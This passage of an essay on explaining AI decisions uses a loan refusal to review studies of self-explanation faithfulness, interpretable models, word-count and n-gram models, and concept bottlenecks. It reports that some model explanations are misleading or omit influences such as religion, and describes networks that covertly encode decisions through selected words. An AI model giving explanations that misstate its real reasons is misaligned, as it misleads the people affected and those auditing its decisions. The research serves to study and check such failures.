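*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decisions in similar cases. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a person earns more than $50,000. Another model then saw the description and the answer and predicted what the first model would say about a similar person, who differed in at most two facts. It did this once with the explanation and once without.

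Their measure divides the simulatability score by the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier example of simulatability, accuracy rose from 65% to 80%. That is 15 of the 35 possible points, or a gain of 43%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% for the worst model to 37% for the best. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

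These tasks resemble a loan decision, and all 18 models' explanations helped. But most of the possible improvement was missing, and randomness in the models' answers was not the main reason. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, while someone who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have reached 77.8%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations worked better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and other models' explanations gave 31.7%. Models with no access to the GPT-5 models' computations could therefore provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of it may come from a general sense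 of which facts matter in such cases.

For the models whose results Mayne and colleagues list separately, between 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models that read them to predict the next case got it wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car hit the men, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it steered the car into the men.

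In the income task, changing someone's race, sex or age didn't make misleading explanations more likely than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is consistent with the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which models rarely mentioned religion. If an applicant's religion changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that ignores it will still predict nearly all the decisions correctly. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and can't guarantee much about the worst case.

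### Training models to report on themselves

A model's report about itself is easier to check when the right answer is already known. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on choices made with hidden formulas much like the imaginary lender's. They invented a formula for each of 100 characters. Macbeth's, for choosing a flat, had five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each character's choices during training, but never the weights.

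The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights they were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights. The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and those in use, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
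| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random and might, for example, make Macbeth prefer low ceilings, so the models couldn't have guessed them by common sense. They also couldn't have inferred them from their own choices, which weren't part of the conversation. This is good evidence against Sarkar's general claim. The second round of training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

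Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning the choices may also have taught the models to describe them correctly. Accuracy matters more to a lender than the mechanism, but it is still limited. A correlation of 0.75 means the stated weights account for about 56% of the variation in the real ones. In addition, the experiment tested reports about general preferences, while an applicant wants to know about one decision.

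In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question closer to his. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They could check every report by removing the hint and running the model again.

Before training, Qwen was completely right 8.9% of the time, and it rarely predicted that its answer would change. A copy of Qwen trained on such questions was completely right 83.4% of the time, while a similar-sized Llama model with the same training reached 58.1% when predicting what Qwen would do. This advantage for self-explanation is much larger than the one Mayne and colleagues found, although the trained copy was describing the original Qwen, not itself.

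So training does improve a model's reports of its reasons, at least for questions whose answers we can check. A lender could remove phrases from thousands of old letters, record how the decisions change, and train a copy of its model to predict the results. For a new letter, the copy could then quickly suggest which phrases mattered. But it would be wrong in some cases, and the lender could instead remove the phrases and see whether the decision changes. Such training also can't teach a model to report influences that nobody thought to test. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods.

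### Which reasons could the applicant rely on?

Suppose the lender lets the model write the refusal letter. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a model state its conclusion first and then defend it with evidence, as lawyers do. The aim is to justify the answer well, not to describe how the model reached it. On yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance, four small open models were right 83.9% of the time with this format and 78.6% when told to think step by step. The paper's "faithfulness" measures count features such as technical terms and phrases like "based on", so they don't show that the text reports what caused the answer. Qian and colleagues also warn that a well-structured defence can make a wrong answer more convincing.

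A defence is still useful if the applicant can check it. Here are five claims that the model might put in the letter:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "You wrote that you missed two payments last spring." | The applicant can look at his own letter |
| "Our policy is to refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year." | The lender can show him the written policy |
| "The missed payments were the main reason for our decision." | The lender can edit the letter in several ways and run the model many times |
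| "Without them, we would have approved your loan." | The lender can remove them and see how often the model approves |
| "Your name and religion played no part." | Someone has to compare decisions across many applications |

The applicant can rely on the first two claims once he has checked them, because they don't depend on the model having information about its own workings. If the first is wrong, he has found a mistake he can ask the lender to correct. He shouldn't rely on the third or fourth just because the model wrote them. They are reasonable guesses that the lender can test, and the applicant would have reason to believe them if the tests supported them.

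The fifth claim shouldn't be in the letter unless someone has made the comparison. Given the results of the loan experiment, a model's statement that it ignored the applicant's religion is very weak evidence that it did.

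## Why not use a simple interpretable model instead?

The imaginary lender's two-fact formula gives the exact reasons for every refusal, without probes or repeated runs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use such models for important decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret. She expects this to reduce accuracy little or not at all. She is right or nearly right for many tables of data, but her argument doesn't hold for language.

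### Rudin's case

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes accuracy and explainability as generally trending in opposite directions. Many people believe this trade-off is necessary, which Rudin calls a myth. She limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for missed payments and years in the job, where she writes that simple models often do about as well as neural networks. The choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound, because they arrive as raw pixels and sound files.

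Rudin's view grew out of a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables from the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made larger gains when they could read a model, notice errors in the data, and correct them. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says she started with a black box whose repair suggestions made no sense, and that the power engineers helped find the faults once she showed them models they could understand.

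A black box might also have improved with the corrected data, so the project is better evidence that readable models help people correct their data than that they predict better. But people had to find the mistakes first, and the black box hadn't helped them do that.

Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

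| Person | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else with more than three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| Everyone else | No arrest |

On data from Broward County in Florida, the list made both kinds of mistake about as often as COMPAS did. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, and a prisoner may never find out that an error kept him in jail. The list needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. People can also see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can argue about whether it should.

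But COMPAS is a model designed by experts, not a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but it is little evidence of whether complicated models predict better than simple ones. Neither model is very accurate. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, while a formula using only age and earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time.

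Rudin's general explanation for such results is that the data are noisy. Suppose 100 past borrowers filled in the lender's form identically, and 70 of them repaid. A model given only the form has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be right about at most 70, however many parameters it has, and a one-line rule can do just as well. Rudin told AIhub that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. She also argues that when many different models fit the data equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, some of them are probably simple.

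But what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. The 100 borrowers may have written very different letters, and a model that takes the letters as input might distinguish some of the 30 from the 70.

Rudin also blames the profit motive for the use of black boxes. Companies can charge for every prediction a secret model makes, but hardly anyone would pay to license a model that consists of three rules. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

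### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin writes that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model's computation in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of applicants, no applicant can tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

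She adds that an explanation can predict a model's output well and still use facts that the model doesn't. A model that predicts arrests from age and earlier offences may never use race, but because these facts are correlated with race, an explanation that does use race could closely match its predictions. A defendant given that explanation would believe that his race counted against him, even though the original model had no access to it.

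This argument is convincing for any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but less so for a statement about one decision. For example, the statement "When we took the missed payments out of your letter, refusals fell from 90 in 100 runs to 25" is true even though it is far shorter than the language model.

Rudin's own paper shows that a reason can be short, partial and correct. She imagines a lender with hundreds of rules, each of which is enough for a refusal. If an applicant breaks one, the lender only needs to show him that rule. This leaves out nearly all of the model but tells him nothing false. In 2023, Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik even published a way to summarise a credit model's predictions with rules that match its predictions for past customers. She would rather call such rules summaries than explanations, which is fair, because they needn't describe how the model computes.

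Unlike the experiment on the letter, the rule also holds for everyone else who breaks it. A short account of a complicated model can therefore be right, but then it probably covers very little.

### What a readable model looks like

To learn a rule list, CORELS searches for the one that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. A decision tree is similar to a rule list, except that either answer to a question can lead to another question.

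The lender's formula is a linear model. Such a model is sparse if it uses only a few of the available facts. Doctors often use a version with whole-number weights, called a scoring system, because they can add up the points by hand. An algorithm can choose the points, for example from −10 to 10, by balancing accuracy against the number of facts the model uses.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

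z = constant + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(years in job)

The linear formula adds 0.9 to z for every missed payment. A GAM might add 0.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second, if the data show that one missed payment is often an accident. Anyone can read each contribution off a graph, and the contributions still add up exactly to z.

A GAM can also contain a few terms for pairs of facts. One such term is enough to get the earlier example right, in which the hospital stay mattered only if the applicant had also missed payments:

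z = −2 + 4 × missed − 2 × missed × hospital

Here "missed" and "hospital" are 1 if the letter mentions them and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction is easy to write down, but it is hard to extract the two facts from the letter.

Readable models don't escape the Rashomon effect. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that GAMs with similar accuracy can have noticeably different curves.

### How much accuracy do they cost on tables?

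*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones. Newer work compares better models of both kinds. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, a popular kind of GAM, compete well with random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Its comparison draws on the documentation of the software that implements these machines, so it isn't fully independent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds GAMs competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but says they lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on many features acting together.

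It is hard to know in advance which interpretable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas tended to perform best at predicting a number. For choosing between two classes, as in a loan decision, no method was reliably best, and the properties of the data didn't help predict which one would be, so a lender would have to try several.

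Credit has been a test case for Rudin's argument. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and her team won a prize for an additive model.

Black-box models have improved since. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 borrower datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Without further training, it takes data on a lender's past customers, their outcomes and new applicants, and predicts which applicants will default. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best tree-based method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted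 as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid, so guessing gives 0.5.

In two further experiments, they varied the data and included logistic regression, the same type of model as the lender's formula:

| Data | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

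Logistic regression was almost level with CatBoost when there were only 750 borrowers, and slightly ahead when defaults were very rare. But in the middle row, out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, logistic regression would rank about 72 correctly and TabPFN-3 about 78. That difference would matter to a bank and to reliable borrowers whom the simpler model refuses.

So the trade-off is at least partly real in credit, at least if the readable model is a plain logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues didn't test explainable boosting machines or other GAMs, which might close part of the gap. Logistic regression was also more accurate on the average default rate. Its prediction was off by only 0.08 percentage points, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. A bank can correct for that underprediction only if it knows about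 it.

TabPFN-3 is hard to explain, which is the problem simple models were meant to avoid. It belongs to a family of transformers, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that very little is known about how these models work internally. But a pretrained network can still produce an interpretable model. GAMformer, an earlier system described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), takes a table as input and outputs the curves of a GAM, which people can read without understanding the network.

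### From a form to a letter

Rudin doesn't claim to have an interpretable replacement for a language model. She told AIhub in August 2026 that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, she called language the toughest frontier and compared these systems to a smoothie, in which you can't tell where the ingredients went.

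Suppose the lender tries to replace its language model with a formula that works directly on the letter. The form had columns for missed payments and years in the job, but the letter has only words. The obvious choice is to give each word a column that holds the number of times it occurs. Researchers call this a bag of words because it ignores word order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, every letter becomes a row of 50,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

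These columns are readable, but they aren't meaningful in Rudin's sense. "Missed" counts against someone who missed two payments, in favour of someone who has never missed one, and not at all for someone who missed his daughter while she was in hospital. A single weight for "missed" can't be right for all three. In the power-grid project, people worked on the features until they could build a simple model from the messy records, including repair notes. To handle letters on any subject, people would have to do the same for everything anyone might write.

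The lender could add columns for pairs of words, so that "never" and "missed" together get their own weight. But 50,000 words form about 1.25 billion pairs, and reading one weight a second would take 40 years. The lender also couldn't learn all these weights from its own records. A 300-word letter contains at most 44,850 pairs, so even 10,000 letters with no repeated pairs would leave nearly two thirds of the possible pairs unseen. Real letters repeat common pairs, so the unseen share would be far higher. Pairs also aren't enough for a sentence like "I have never, as far as I know, missed a payment except in March", and groups of three words would require some 21 trillion columns.

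A large decision tree has a similar problem. If each letter passes through 20 yes-or-no questions, the tree can have more than a million endpoints. The lender could show the applicant the 20 answers that led to the refusal, just as it could show him one rule out of hundreds. But the questions would be like "Does the letter contain 'spring'?" and "Does 'two' occur more than once?" He could verify every step and still not understand why those answers should lead to a refusal.

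So far the answer has been one of two labels. A language model can also write the refusal letter, translate it into Polish or summarise it for the loan officer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word replies, too many for anyone to write a rule for each. We could choose one word at a time, as language models do, but then each step is a choice among 50,000 labels. Even a linear model that looked only at the previous word would need 2.5 billion weights.

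Simple models also have to learn every task from scratch. The lender's formula depends on past customers with known outcomes, and a CORELS list for sorting complaints would need complaints that someone had already sorted. A person can tell a pretrained language model in one sentence to pick out complaints about a branch that opened last week. The language model may do this badly, but the simple model can't do it until someone has labelled examples. Even TabPFN-3 needs labelled rows as input.

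### A language model made of counts

There is an older kind of language model that anyone can trace completely. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 before it by counting:

P(next token | previous tokens) = count(previous tokens and next token) / count(previous tokens)

Suppose, treating words as tokens, that "missed two" occurs 100 times in the training text:

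| Next word | Count |
|---|---|
| payments | 60 |
| trains | 25 |
| calls | 15 |

The model gives "payments" a probability of 60%. If someone asks why, we can show them the 60 sentences. Nothing else influenced the prediction, so this explanation is complete and faithful.

A table of word counts gives poor predictions for phrases it doesn't contain. Suppose the training text often contains "my son was in hospital" but never "my stepdaughter was in hospital". A model that predicts from the previous four words gives "hospital" a probability of zero after "my stepdaughter was in", or divides zero by zero if those four words never occur either. The usual remedy, called backoff, is to drop the earliest word and try again. After two steps the model has only "was in" to predict from, which could precede almost anything. It can't use its counts for "son", because "son" and "stepdaughter" are separate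 entries in the table. A neural network can give the two words similar hidden states, so that what it learns about one carries over to the other.

Longer phrases give the model more context, but more of them are missing from the text it is built from, since 50,000 words can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that even a table of only the five-token phrases that occur in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes.

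Their system avoids the table by sorting the positions in the training text alphabetically by what follows them, which lets it find any phrase within milliseconds. For each prediction, it finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training text, and counts which tokens came next there. A prediction counted as correct if it gave the actual next token a probability above 50%. With 360 billion tokens of training text, the system correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in new human-written documents, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token phrases. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it was correct more than three quarters of the time.

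Although the model only counts, it also improved the predictions of neural models when Liu and colleagues averaged the two. For Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, averaging lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

But the counting model did best at completing text that somebody had written before, such as long words, stock phrases and names. When the researchers used the combined model to write text, it sometimes produced completely irrelevant tokens and went off topic. They conclude that it isn't ready to replace neural language models.

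The model would judge the loan letter very poorly. In the human-written documents, the typical match was only six tokens long. If the lender added the question "Should we approve or refuse this loan?" after the letter, the match would probably lie entirely within the question, and the answer would depend on what usually follows those words on the internet. The lender could give the applicant a completely faithful explanation by listing every document that contributed to the answer, but the list would show that his letter had made no difference.

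### When counting words is enough

For sorting texts into a few groups, word counts can work surprisingly well. In 2015, Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun tested logistic regressions that used counts of words or short phrases. Four years later, Zhilin Yang and colleagues tested XLNet, a pretrained language model with a few hundred million parameters, on the same datasets. The table shows how often each was right, with the best of the counting models for each task:

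| Task | Counting words or phrases | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sort news into four subjects | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| Sort encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Tell positive from negative Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Guess a Yelp review's stars, from one to five | 59.9% | 73.0% |

Words like "striker" and "goalkeeper" reveal an article's topic, whatever order they come in. A review's star rating depends more on how its parts fit together, such as whether wonderful food made up for a two-hour wait. The language model was 13 points better at predicting star ratings. Small gaps can also be misleading. When telling positive reviews from negative ones, the word-counting model was only three points worse but made about three times as many mistakes.

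XLNet is old and tiny by 2026 standards, so a current model might widen the gap on star ratings. It could hardly widen the gap on the encyclopedia entries, because there were almost no mistakes left to correct.

The largest counting models had weights for half a million phrases, far too many for anyone to read. But a prediction depends only on the phrases that occur in the text, so the exact explanation for a short review may be a list of a few dozen numbers. That is much better than any explanation we can get from a large language model, and it takes very little computation.

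### Choosing between them

A reasonable rule is to use the simple model if people can list the relevant facts in advance, the answer is a number or one of a few labels, enough past cases have known outcomes, and a test on new cases shows no loss of accuracy that would matter to the people affected. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving up to a GAM if necessary, and measuring what each step gains. Rudin goes further and suggests that organisations that introduce a black box could be required to publish how well interpretable models do on the same task. A bank's applicants could then see what the bank had gained by giving up an exact explanation.

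By this rule, the bank can sort its incoming post with word counts, and it should decide most car loans using the form and a formula or a GAM. It could add a question to the form about illness in the family, and the model would then need only one extra term for missed payments combined with a hospital stay. But the bank can't add a question for everything an applicant might want to explain. For letters that explain something the form doesn't cover, it needs a person, or a language model that turns the text into facts a simple model can use.

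## Can a language model read the text and a simple model decide?

A lender can have a language model answer a few fixed questions about each letter, then use a formula to decide from the answers alone. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because all the information the formula uses must pass through a short list of named quantities, or concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced it for images in 2020, and others have since adapted it to text.

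### Three questions about the letter

Suppose the lender fits a logistic regression to old letters whose writers' repayments it knows. These are the questions, with invented weights and the language model's answers for the applicant's letter:

| Question | Weight for "yes" | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he say he missed two or more payments? | +2.5 | Yes | +2.5 |
| Does he give a temporary cause for missing them? | −1.5 | No | 0 |
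| Has he been in the same job for at least three years? | −1.0 | Yes | −1.0 |

With a constant of −0.5, the score z is 1.0 and the probability of refusal is 73%. The lender refuses anyone at 50% or more, so it refuses him and sends him the table.

He objects to the second answer, since he wrote that he missed the payments while his daughter was in hospital. The language model may have answered "no" because the letter doesn't explicitly say that her hospital stay caused the missed payments. A loan officer reads the sentence and changes the answer to "yes". This lowers z to −0.5 and the probability of refusal to 38%, so the lender approves the loan. Nobody had to run the language model again or guess how it would react to a different letter.

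We still don't know why the language model answered "no", and the name at the bottom of the letter could have influenced it. But the name can now affect the decision only by changing one of three answers, and anyone can check those answers against the letter. This works only if the questions have right answers. If the lender asked "Does the applicant sound reliable?", we couldn't check the answer against the letter, and the name could again influence the decision without anyone noticing.

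More questions also mean more mistakes. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about one letter in seven will have at least one wrong answer when there are three questions, and nearly four in five will when there are 30.

### How accurate is it?

A language model can also come up with the questions, as GPT-4 does in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023). The system starts with no questions and looks for texts it gets wrong. For example, two restaurant reviews might both praise the food and atmosphere, although one gives three stars and the other five. Given such cases, GPT-4 might suggest asking about the variety of the menu. The system keeps a new question only if it improves the predictions enough, and stops after 30 rounds. GPT-4 then answers the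 questions for each text, quoting the passages that support its answers, and a linear formula turns the answers into a prediction.

Ludan and colleagues tried this on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. Here is how often the system was right on six of them, compared with two language models that answered directly:

| Task | Questions and formula | GPT-4, shown up to ten examples | GPT-3.5, trained on the task |
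|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Positive or negative Amazon review | 97.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Topic of a news story | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Type of patent | 46.4% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| Fake or real news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |

With 250 test texts, the differences in the first three rows are too small to mean much, but the difference for fake news is large. Ludan and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's opinions of the food and the service can be judged separately and added up, but that whether a claim is true may depend on when somebody made it, which a plain linear formula can't capture.

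GPT-4's answers were also worse for fake news, matching those of crowd workers only 57% of the time, compared with 82% for restaurant reviews. One question was about fact-checking, and GPT-4 had no outside sources to check against. Newer models probably answer such questions better, but a lender should still expect worse answers to "Is this applicant telling the truth?" than to "Does he say he missed two payments?"

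Asking a large model every question about every text takes a lot of computation. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that asking 476 questions about each of 560,000 encyclopedia entries would take 267 million requests. They instead add a layer to a small pretrained model, RoBERTa, and train each neuron in it to match one concept. A linear layer then makes the decision. The resulting model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary RoBERTa's on all four datasets they tried, and slightly higher on two.

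Other papers save work in different ways. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) uses a small language model to label the concepts. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) bases predictions on the similarity between texts and concepts, for tasks with only a few labelled examples. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a network that learns its own concepts at several layers. Nobody has to list the concepts in advance, but somebody then has to work out what each one means, as with sparse autoencoders.

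### Questions about patients

Medicine seems a natural use, because doctors' notes contain information that forms have no field for. *ClinStructor* (2025) proposes extracting all relevant facts from clinical notes in a single step, and criticises Ludan and colleagues' repeated rounds as too resource-intensive for large datasets.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, worked with a hospital that already had a formula for predicting which heart-failure patients would soon be readmitted. They added four yes-or-no questions about the clinical notes to this formula, such as whether a note mentions a history of drug use. Their method searches for good questions by repeatedly dropping one, having a language model suggest replacements based on part of the data, and testing these on the rest.

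The questions raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 new patients. The 95% interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the real gain could be very small, although Feng and colleagues call the result substantially better. More encouragingly, four clinicians rated the questions' relevance at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.1 or less for the hospital's original measurements and the questions that other methods found. Some questions also concerned things the hospital could change, such as whether anyone had scheduled a follow-up appointment.

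The method combines predictions from several sets of questions, so the full explanation for a patient is longer than a single table like the applicant's. It is still much easier to follow than a neural network.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The formula's arithmetic is exact, but the explanation can mislead if a concept contains information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage.

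Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to give the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network had to decide from those two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer was always "not a 4" and "not a 5". The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

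The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, but its probabilities depended on how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. The second network used this information about the digit's shape. In another experiment, three independent facts determined the answer, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained both parts of the model together, it reached an AUC of 0.999. The true values of the two facts would have allowed only 0.875, so the bottleneck must also have passed on information about the third.

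Suppose the language model answers the question about the loan applicant's job with a probability. It gives 0.97 for a well-written letter and 0.91 for one with spelling mistakes, although both applicants say they have been with their firm for four years. If spelling is correlated with repayment in the old letters, the formula can use this difference to predict repayment. The applicant who made the spelling mistakes would then read that his job had counted less in his favour.

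The obvious remedy is to allow only "yes" and "no" as concept values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the right answer. Accuracy was still high with probabilities, but fell to about 50%, as it should, with yes-or-no values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that a model that learns its concepts separately and passes on only yes-or-no values has no leakage by definition.

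Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture more about the digits than one might expect. Their worry makes sense for long lists, since thirty yes-or-no answers have over a billion possible combinations, enough to hold a hidden code. Three answers have only eight combinations, and a loan officer can check each answer against the letter.

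Leakage may also explain some of Sun and colleagues' high accuracy. They had ChatGPT propose concepts for each class, then set a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class. For example, if "good food" is a concept for positive restaurant reviews, a negative review that praises the dessert gets a score of zero for it. The neuron for "good food" may therefore learn something closer to "good food, in a review that is positive overall". Sun and colleagues describe this step as correcting mistaken scores, and it must sometimes do that. It raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. But it also uses the right answer to decide what a concept means, so explaining a prediction by "good food" may be partly circular.

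A question can also restate the decision. Ludan and colleagues found that 15% of the questions their system produced did this. The answer to "Does the letter give grounds for refusal?" would greatly help the lender's formula predict the decision, but it would not explain the decision to the applicant.

### Letting one network choose the words

Another design uses two networks. The first selects a few words from the letter, and the second decides from those words alone. If the second network receives only "missed two payments", the applicant's name apparently can't have affected the decision.

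Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when developers train the two networks together, the first can make the decision itself and signal it to the second. In their example, the first network could pass on only one pixel of a handwritten digit, yet the second named the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel can't show which digit it came from, but the first network had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to encode the answer.

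In the same way, the first network might select "spring" from letters it classifies as refusals and "car" from letters it classifies as approvals. The second would learn to refuse when it receives "spring" and approve when it receives "car". The lender could then truthfully tell an applicant that the second network had received only the word "spring", but his name could have determined which word the first network selected.

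The first network can also leave out a fact that matters to every decision. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, which rises when the heart is injured, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The first network can use the blood test to select the right image but leave the test itself out of the selection, so the doctor would never learn that it had mattered.

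To detect such signals, they train a separate network on randomly chosen parts of the input. Because the choice is random, it contains no code, and the network can learn only from the parts themselves. If it can't predict a refusal from "spring", the word was probably a signal. The retraining test described earlier, ROAR, could miss this because the new model might learn the code too. Even when the selected words contain no hidden signal, the second network is usually a neural network as well, so we still can't explain how it gets from those words to its prediction.

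### Using the language model only in training

The lender could instead use a language model to build a simple model and then switch the language model off. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, do this with a version of the phrase-counting formula:

z = constant + Σ w · φ(phrase)

Here φ(phrase) is the list of numbers that BERT, a small language model, produces for one phrase on its own, and w is a list of weights learned from the training texts. Multiplying the two lists gives each phrase a single score. The lender can calculate these scores in advance and store them in a dictionary, so to assess a letter it only has to look up the phrases and add their scores. The method can also score phrases that never occurred in the old letters, because BERT represents similar phrases similarly, but the lender would have to run BERT once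 for each new phrase.

| Task | Counting phrases | With BERT's help in training | BERT itself, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Requiring an exact explanation lowers accuracy here by four to six percentage points. Singh and colleagues reduced the loss to about half a point on average by using the simple model for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest. A lender could do the same, but the applicants left without an exact explanation would be the difficult cases, who probably need one most. The formula also misses interactions between separate phrases.

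### Programs that a computer can run

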